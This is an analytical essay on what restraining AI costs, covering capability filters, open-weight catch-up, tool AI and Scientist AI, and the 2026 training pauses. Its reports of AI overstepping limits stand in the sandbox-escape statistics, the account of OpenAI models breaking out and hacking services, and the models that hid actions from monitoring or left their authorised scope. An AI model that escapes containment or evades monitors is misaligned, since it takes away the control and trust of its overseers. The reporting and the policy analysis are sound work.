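The loss is smaller if another model can do nearly as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a protein design test, compared with 82.6 per cent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But unvetted scientists get Opus with its filters on, so their loss may be larger. On the other hand, designing a protein is only an early step towards a drug. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many obstacles in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

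Customers also face some direct burdens. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that customers have to pay for some requests that the biology filter blocks before the model answers. At launch, Fable users also had to let Anthropic keep their requests and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic is now introducing a system that keeps these records in the customer's own storage.

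In the earlier illustration, a one-year delay to AI cost $12 trillion. A narrow limit that instead destroyed 5 per cent of the value AI would add over the same ten years would cost $3.3 trillion, a little over a quarter as much. It would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points.

Five per cent is probably too high, because Fable's filters intervened in a smaller share of sessions even at launch, and Opus could answer most of the blocked requests. At 0.5 per cent, the cost over ten years would be only $330 billion. But the blocked sessions may be worth much more than average if they include the search for new medicines. Unlike a one-year delay, the limit would also keep adding to the cost for as long as it stayed in place.

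### Biology and cybersecurity

Nuclear weapons are probably the easiest case. Hardly anyone outside a few governments has a good reason to ask for help with a warhead, so limiting such help takes almost nothing away from the public. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed together and tested on hundreds of artificial requests, some worrying and some harmless.

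A limit on questions about biological weapons can block almost as little useful work if it stays narrow. It blocks more if it has to cover the research that leads up to a weapon, because medicine uses much of the same research. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic found that its Mythos models were good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

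Cybersecurity is harder still, because a security team searching its own program for a flaw does the same work as a criminal searching for one to use. Since September, Anthropic has tried to separate the two by letting the public find flaws but not write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The distinction is sensible, but defenders write exploits too, for example to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, need most of an attacker's skills.

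Defenders who can't use the best model may miss flaws that others will find. In a test with 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3 per cent. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of the previous version. A limit on cyber abilities can therefore reduce safety as well as cost money. Anthropic has reduced the risk to safety by letting business customers scan their code with Mythos through a separate product, even if they have not passed the vetting for direct access.

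Training data does not offer an easy solution either. In tests of GRAM, researchers removed a module for cybersecurity without making the model worse at predicting other text. But they did not check whether the model could still write secure programs, which is what most customers would care about.

So a limit on cybersecurity should cost more than one on weapons biology. Yet the public can now use Fable to look for software flaws but not for most biology research. Anthropic explains its caution about biology by how large a disaster could be, not by the low value of the work it blocks. Expected harm also mattered more than price in the case for the Montreal Protocol. A company may accept an expensive limit in one field and reject a cheaper one in another if it thinks the first danger is much worse.

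### How long withholding helps

A company can keep an ability from the public only until somebody else offers it without limits. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run privately. Its developer can't vet users, screen their requests or take the model back, and users can often remove its safeguards.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cybersecurity skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a longer test, in which a model has to attack a simulated company network by itself, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months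 through most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show what any of these models could do against a well-protected company.

If the same lag applied to the first Mythos model, released to vetted users in April 2026, open models would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against such predictions because Mythos was an unusually large advance. Later evidence supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test of a newer Chinese model, which beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The newer model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Withholding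 a model may therefore work for longer after a big advance, though nobody has measured how much longer.

A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity because companies that have the strongest model first can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get anything similar. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, which also makes the limit less burdensome because the people who need the ability most keep it. A few months help less in biology, where new vaccines and treatments usually take years. AISI's figures cover only cybersecurity, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months, so the delay in biology may not be much longer.

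Filtering the training data could make a limit on a model's biology abilities last longer, because filtering still works after people have downloaded the model. It is cheap for each developer if the results of O'Brien and colleagues hold for larger models. But one strong model trained without a filter would be enough to make those abilities widely available. Some developers may not bother to filter, even at a small cost, because they pay that cost themselves while most of the benefit goes to other people.

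### Harm that no user asks for

Vetting and request filters guard mainly against people who want to do harm. They help much less when a general AI system acts against its operators' wishes, because the user's request may be innocent.

Anthropic tested its models for such behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs). The models could solve most of the tasks only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is a clear improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also more often suspected that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in real use.

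Narrow limits may help a little. A filter that blocks exploits might catch a system that tried to write one for its own purposes, and a model without knowledge of dangerous viruses is less likely to make one. Anthropic also blocks requests for help with a few tasks in building frontier models, which could make it harder for outsiders to use Fable to develop more capable systems. But that limit applies to customers, and Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its own research.

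The abilities that would make a disobedient system dangerous are mostly general ones that customers pay for, such as planning long tasks, writing programs and working for hours without supervision. Removing them would mean building a different kind of AI, such as one that answers questions but does not act. The cost of doing so depends on how much of an agent's work the replacement could do.

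## Whether safer kinds of AI could serve as substitutes

Some researchers think society could keep most of AI's benefits without building general systems that act on their own. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (the range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A program that predicts protein shapes can be far better than any person at that one task, but it runs only when someone asks it to.

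The proposal is to forgo only systems that rate highly on all three properties, at least until developers can show that those systems are secure. The remaining systems would have to serve as substitutes, as other chemicals did for CFCs.

### Bounded services and tool AI

An early version of the idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a particular task. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) summarises each service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. No single system would need a long-term goal. To develop a vaccine, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose designs and another predict side effects, while people chose among the results.

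Drexler's suggestion was also a forecast, and the forecast was only partly right, because AI companies now usually train one general model and sell it for thousands of tasks. He also allowed for agents. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as calling them one class of product among others, which customers could buy or do without.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called for governments to impose worldwide caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast it runs. The speed cap would stop the most general systems from working much faster than people can follow. Under the training cap, a developer could use half its computation for broad training and half for one field, which might produce superhuman skill in that field and nearly human ability elsewhere. Developers could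 also connect several systems that exchange messages people can read.

Aguirre claims that such "tool AI" could provide nearly all the benefits people really want. He admits that some advances would come more slowly, and that connected systems may take more work to build and be less powerful than one giant agent. He answers that the cap would remove the more powerful competitor. The Montreal Protocol similarly assured firms that rivals would not keep selling cheap CFCs.

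How much people would lose under Aguirre's cap depends on when governments adopt it. He suggested that the dangerous threshold might lie near 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. In early 2024, a cap at that level would have left almost every product on sale. Developers have since trained many larger models, so the same cap would now take away products that millions of people use.

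### Scientist AI

The most detailed design comes from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals. In research, it would generate several theories that fit the data and suggest experiments likely to show which is right. People would run the experiments and add the results to the data. The system could also estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

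Bengio thinks current training methods encourage hidden goals in two ways. Language models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like.

To keep a Scientist AI from imitating people, its developers would label most statements in its training data as claims that somebody made. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the data would record only that the company said so. The system would have to estimate separately whether that is true.

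To keep the system from learning to influence events, developers would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose it has to forecast whether a bank will fail. A forecast of failure may lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail, while a forecast of survival may persuade them to stay, allowing it to survive. Since either forecast could make itself true, a system rewarded for correct forecasts could learn to influence events. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that people consult such a system because they want to act on its answers. Bengio's team would train it on a fixed set of data and use separate software, which people can inspect, to choose between self-fulfilling answers.

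*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be safe. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

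Nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The team expects R to be tiny because serious harm would require the system to underestimate danger in many answers that fit together, which is unlikely by chance. It expects C to be small because training does not reward the effects of an answer. Both expectations are reasonable, but the argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also sets requirements for labelling the training data but gives no method for doing it, and the labelling may prove very hard.

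Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's published research so far includes the design, the safety argument and experiments showing that existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety argument. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

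In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million. Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million (TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*). The total is less than a thousandth of what five large American companies plan to invest in 2026. This funding gap matters because Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a system has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would need to train models as large as the ones it hopes to monitor.

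Scientist AI is also less of a substitute for agents than it first appears. LawZero's first products will monitor other companies' agents, and LawZero is already researching ways to add agency to its own system. Good monitoring would make agents safer but would not give users a reason to do without them. Research is the only area where Bengio and his colleagues clearly describe how a Scientist AI could do the work of agents.

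### Forbidding only what does not exist yet

Developers would also give up less if restraint left existing products alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which also backs LawZero, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak to Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

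Customers wouldn't have to give up anything under this prohibition, since nobody yet depends on superintelligence. People could also keep finding uses for existing models. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth.

Investors would still lose money, because they are paying for future systems. Anthropic could get part of the sales growth it needs to meet its spending commitments by selling present models to more people. But if investors also expect income from much stronger models, a credible ban on them would reduce the company's value as soon as a government announced it. Company accounts do not show how much of the expected growth depends on stronger models.

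A ban on something that does not exist can look expensive to those who hope to build it. Bengio's 2025 paper cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today. The estimate is speculative, but if it were right, a 1 per cent chance of capturing 1 per cent of that sum would be worth $1 trillion to a company.

The prohibition would probably also affect some products that are not superintelligent. Developers cannot tell exactly what a large training run will produce, so a cautious regulator would have to set the limit below the level considered dangerous. A wider safety margin would rule out a larger number of useful models.

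### Why agents may be worth more than tools

LawZero says its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, customers pay for more than accurate answers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that AI agents will outcompete tool AIs because agents can act, and that acting will also make them more intelligent.

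People would usually rather have a job done for them than get advice on how to do it. Having a person approve each step also slows the work. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine to do and one to check. If AI does the nine hours' work in six minutes, the job takes 66 minutes with the human check and six without it, so the unchecked agent is 11 times as fast. If a better model needs only one minute, the job takes 61 minutes with the check, and the unchecked agent is 61 times as fast. Keeping a person involved therefore slows the work by a larger factor as AI improves.

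People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people play with the help of computers. These teams did well at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes decided more and more games. He also reports that the US Air Force has found it very hard to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, which creates pressure to let the machines do more.

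Gwern argues that a system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run. He adds that an agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. That conclusion assumes that the agent learns when not to act, which people who worry about agents doubt.

The development of language models gives this argument mixed support. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without acting. Since 2024, though, developers have gained a lot from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the developer rewards those that work. But a model can choose how long to think without permission to send money or run programs on other people's computers. Aguirre's tool AI could keep much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, while Scientist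 AI might lose more of it because its designers restrict the use of rewards.

Users can also turn a tool into an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a programmer published AutoGPT, which feeds the model's output back into the model so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Bengio and his colleagues accept that somebody could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting what happened. *Tools want to become agents* observes that a capable system asked for the best plan might even recommend this itself, since the best plan may be to let the system act.

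Autonomy is therefore the hardest of the three properties to withhold once a system has the other two. In 2024 Aguirre estimated a 90 per cent chance that developers would reach human-level agency by combining techniques they already knew. A company that runs its own model can prevent it from acting autonomously, but it loses that control if it releases the weights.

### What customers chose, and what specialised systems achieved

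The clearest test of demand is in software, where programmers could buy AI tools before they could buy good agents. The tools suggested a few lines of code at a time and left the programmer in charge. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run programs, to the general public in May 2025, and said that the product's annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book that opposes building superintelligence, also says that companies are making AI more agentic because their users want it. Gwern predicted this demand in 2016.

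Biology provides the best evidence on the other side. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has no general abilities or autonomy, but it can predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold required only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4.

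But biologists had spent decades measuring protein shapes and publishing the results, so DeepMind had good data to train AlphaFold on and a clear way to score each prediction. Many other problems lack these advantages. Anthropic's results with protein design suggest that general models have also begun to do well in the same field.

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones within a year. Two DeepMind systems built for mathematics scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text within the contestants' time limit. General models are now also working on research problems.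 Early in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI could solve 1 or 2 per cent of open problems with minimal human help, as The Decoder reported, and models have improved since.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on narrow systems, but the 2025 models did not act in the world. They wrote proofs, which people then marked. Giving up generality therefore seems to be a large sacrifice in mathematics, as giving up autonomy does in software. The proposal requires giving up only one of the three properties, which can differ by field.

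### A test for each use

| Use | What a safer system could do | What people would lose | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and science | Predict structures, suggest theories and experiments | General systems that run whole research projects | Fairly strong that tools achieve a lot; weak on how much agents would add |
| Software | Suggest and explain code, look for flaws | Long jobs finished without a programmer | Strong that customers value agents highly |
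| Office work | Draft, translate, summarise and check documents | Whole tasks done across email, calendars and accounts | Weak, with few direct comparisons |
| Military use | Analyse images, translate, plan supplies | Speed, and weapons that work without a radio link | Moderate, because armed forces keep much of it secret |

Medicine is the most promising case for a substitute because so much of the work is already slow. If a drug takes ten years to develop and human approval of the AI's suggestions adds a month, development takes less than 1 per cent longer. Supervision causes a proportionally larger delay in software because the work is faster.

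A rule against general agents would still hold back some scientific work. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out the whole research process, from the idea to the finished paper. One of the system's papers passed peer review for a workshop at a machine learning conference, although workshops generally have lower standards than the main conference. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to plan the next ones. The proposal could allow some of these because they are not general, even if they are autonomous and very good at their work. An example is a laboratory that searches by itself for better battery materials.

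Office work is harder to judge. An assistant that drafts a letter saves most of the writing time even if a person has to read and send it, and many firms would want that check for legal reasons. Human review would take away more of the time saved on routine jobs that a firm repeats thousands of times, but a narrow agent could handle some of those, such as matching invoices to payments.

Substitutes look weakest in military use. A safer system can help an analyst who has hours to study a photograph, but it is much less useful for a drone cut off from its pilot by enemy jamming. Armed forces also compare their weapons with those of their rivals, so even a slightly slower system may not be a substitute. Aguirre thinks the desire for power drives much of the race to build superhuman AI, and a safe tool that everyone can have does not satisfy that desire.

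The cost of allowing only safer systems depends on how much of AI's value they could deliver. In the earlier illustration, where AI adds one percentage point to growth each year, losing a fifth of the gain would cost about $13 trillion over ten years, close to the cost of a one-year delay. Losing half would cost $33 trillion. After ten years, the losses would continue at $2.4 trillion or $6 trillion a year, respectively, for as long as the restriction lasted. If Aguirre is right that tools can deliver nearly all of that value, the cost would be far lower, but neither he nor his critics have measured how much they can deliver.

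### Paying for substitutes before a ban

*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) proposes that governments and other funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that reduce risk and, where possible, delaying those that increase it. Technologies that reduce risk include substitutes for a risky technology, safety technologies that make it less dangerous, and defensive technologies that protect people from its effects. Governments have already done this for energy by supporting low-emission technologies. Scientist AI could be a substitute in research and a safety technology for agents.

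As a first step, a government can fund substitutes on its own, before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is, and it gets useful tools even if no ban follows. If a ban does follow, people will have less to give up. Bengio and his colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits once they can get many of AI's benefits more safely.

The policy could also backfire. It depends on knowing in advance which technologies will reduce risk, and substitutes can cause harm of their own, as HFCs did. A system with no goals could still help someone design a virus, and a better predictor could become part of a more capable agent.

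Money alone may not be enough either. Research on CFC substitutes stalled while CFCs remained legal, and Dugoua found that patents rose only after a binding limit on CFCs. Public funding can pay for the missing research, but it cannot make customers prefer a slower tool. Funding might be enough to make restraint easy in medicine, where tools already do well, but most software customers would probably keep using agents until a rule made them stop.

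LawZero's first products will monitor AI agents rather than replace them, so they will not settle how much researchers would lose without agents. A government could find out more directly by paying laboratories to attempt the same projects with agents and with non-agentic AI.

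## Whether acting together lowers the cost of slowing AI

A company that replaced its AI agents with slower tools would lose customers to any competitor that kept selling agents, but it would keep most of its customers if every company made the same change. People who think restraint on AI is affordable often reason this way about the pace of development. If most of the cost of slowing down comes from falling behind competitors, an agreement to slow down together could remove most of that cost.

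### How much of the cost is relative

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. Two companies each have models that can do 16-hour tasks. If one of them pauses for two weeks, it ends up about 8 per cent behind on this measure. If it pauses for a year, it misses three doublings, so it still has a 16-hour model when its rival has a 128-hour one. If both pause for the year, neither falls behind, but their customers wait a year longer for a 128-hour model.

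The effect on revenue depends on how readily customers switch. In an invented example, two companies each sell $50 billion of AI a year, and better models would raise that to $60 billion next year. A company that pauses alone might sell only $30 billion, which is $30 billion less than if neither had paused. If both pause, each sells $50 billion again and loses only $10 billion. Two-thirds of the cost of pausing alone is therefore relative, meaning that it arises because the other company continues.

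The world as a whole saves nothing in this way, because the sales one company loses go to the other. A joint pause costs the public more than a lone one, since nobody supplies the better model in the meantime. In the earlier illustration, a year's delay to AI cost the world $12 trillion in forgone output, and an agreement among companies would not reduce that sum. Acting together makes restraint cheaper for the companies and governments that decide on it, but it does not shorten the wait for a patient who needs a new drug.

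### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run for longer, and delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it suspected of having critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had slowed one of its own models for that reason before.

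The large run restarted on 28 August, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says some smaller experiments remained on hold. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work again. This second pause was wider, covering both the training and internal use of the company's frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

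Anthropic was slower to hold back. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan.

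The table applies the four-month doubling to the pauses of known length.

| Pause | Length | Loss against a rival that kept going | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks | 8% | Yes, by 18 August |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | 6% | Yes, on 1 October |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 21% | Planned for January 2027 |

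These loss estimates are probably too high, because the companies did not stop everything. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its first pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects at Anthropic will make up part of the delay, though far from all of it.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Its only figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the AI activity being monitored. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had estimated that a large company could test its models for dangerous abilities for about $25 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion or more that training the next model might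 cost. The two figures measure different things, since testing a finished model takes much less work than watching every agent that uses tools during training. But the gap suggests that safety gets more expensive when companies worry about what models do during development. An agreement would not remove this expense, but it would ensure that careful companies are not the only ones bearing it.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI lost any customers because of the pauses. Its annualized revenue hardly grew between September and November, but a pause in training mostly affects later sales. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites a forecast that the effect might appear in the second half of 2027 if Anthropic's delay runs past January.

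Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering in history, and its shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do much damage. It is not evidence that they welcomed the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and a widely followed index added them on the same day.

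Google's releases in the meantime are the clearest sign that holding back has a relative cost. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents. In September, the head of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call to slow down. The releases do not strictly contradict that, since the call was for more careful development, but a company that keeps releasing models can win customers from rivals that hold theirs back.

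### Why companies will do more together than alone

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, and under its new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that is far ahead can pause for a while and stay ahead. But Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rule like this would seldom require anyone to pause.

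Anthropic's behaviour in November was therefore more restrained than its policy required. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". This is evidence against the strongest version of the relative-cost view, which implies that no company will slow down by itself. However, the delay is short, and according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

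Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a regulator could extend. That is four to six times as long as the wait his company has adopted alone. The comparison is rough, and part of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, since he suggests that the 14 days could grow. But the difference is what one would expect from a company that worries mainly about its rivals.

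### What the letter and the essays ask for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace, so that a slowdown would be possible if people decided they needed one.

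Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further by calling for a slowdown now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are much better subjects for study, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- companies give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's
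- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check compliance

Amodei's case for joint action was that companies could gain time in this way "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. The second step may need new legislation, because competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

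In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and instead proposed a law for frontier companies. Besides the waiting period, the law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. A regulator would set the thresholds and could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people, but they did not explain what would happen to a company that broke them.

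### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also sets up no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

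The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. If companies ever agreed to slow down, someone would have to check whether they had, and outside auditors could help do that.

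The American and Chinese governments have promised even less. After a state visit by President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't assure either government that the other will train its models more slowly.

### Whether outsiders would catch up

The usual objection is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate while American companies stopped for a year, they would be about five months ahead by the end.

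ChinaTalk argues that this is too simple, because Chinese companies improve partly by following American ones. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), buy training materials that have become cheaper, and copy techniques that others have already tested. Without this help, they might be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies could therefore catch up fairly quickly, but they would then have nobody ahead to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for starting with American rules and seeking an international agreement later.

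American companies could slow down partially and still keep most of the lead that their computing power gives them over their Chinese rivals. They have about 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose one doubling, or about a quarter of that lead.

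These estimates rest on little direct evidence about how much distillation helps, and they may be going out of date. Anthropic says new safeguards appear to have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects people to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, Chinese companies will start further behind, but an American slowdown will do less to slow them. Either way, the lag of Chinese models gives the United States some time to act first, though probably not the several years some safety research might need.

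### Whether anyone could check

An agreement would also need a way to check compliance. Embedded evaluators are the most promising method so far, and the first results are mixed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders with good access can evidently find problems that a company missed, but they still rely partly on what the company tells them.

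Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also suspects that a reluctant company could evade any rule on risk reports. The waiting period would be hard to enforce for a similar reason. Safety work is exempt, so an evaluator would have to judge whether an experiment with a new model was meant to make the next one safer or more capable, when often it might do both.

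Countries would find it even harder to check each other's compliance. American companies accept some outside evaluators, and a regulator could question their staff. Neither the hotline nor the dialogue gives the United States or China such access to the other's laboratories.

### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

David Sacks and others suspect that the leading companies want limits for their own benefit. The founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that when rules target companies with large legal teams, those companies get to write the rules and keep others out. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is public. Amodei's proposal would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would first restrict Anthropic and its largest competitors. But he has not specified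 where the frontier begins, so smaller companies can't be sure whether the law would cover them.

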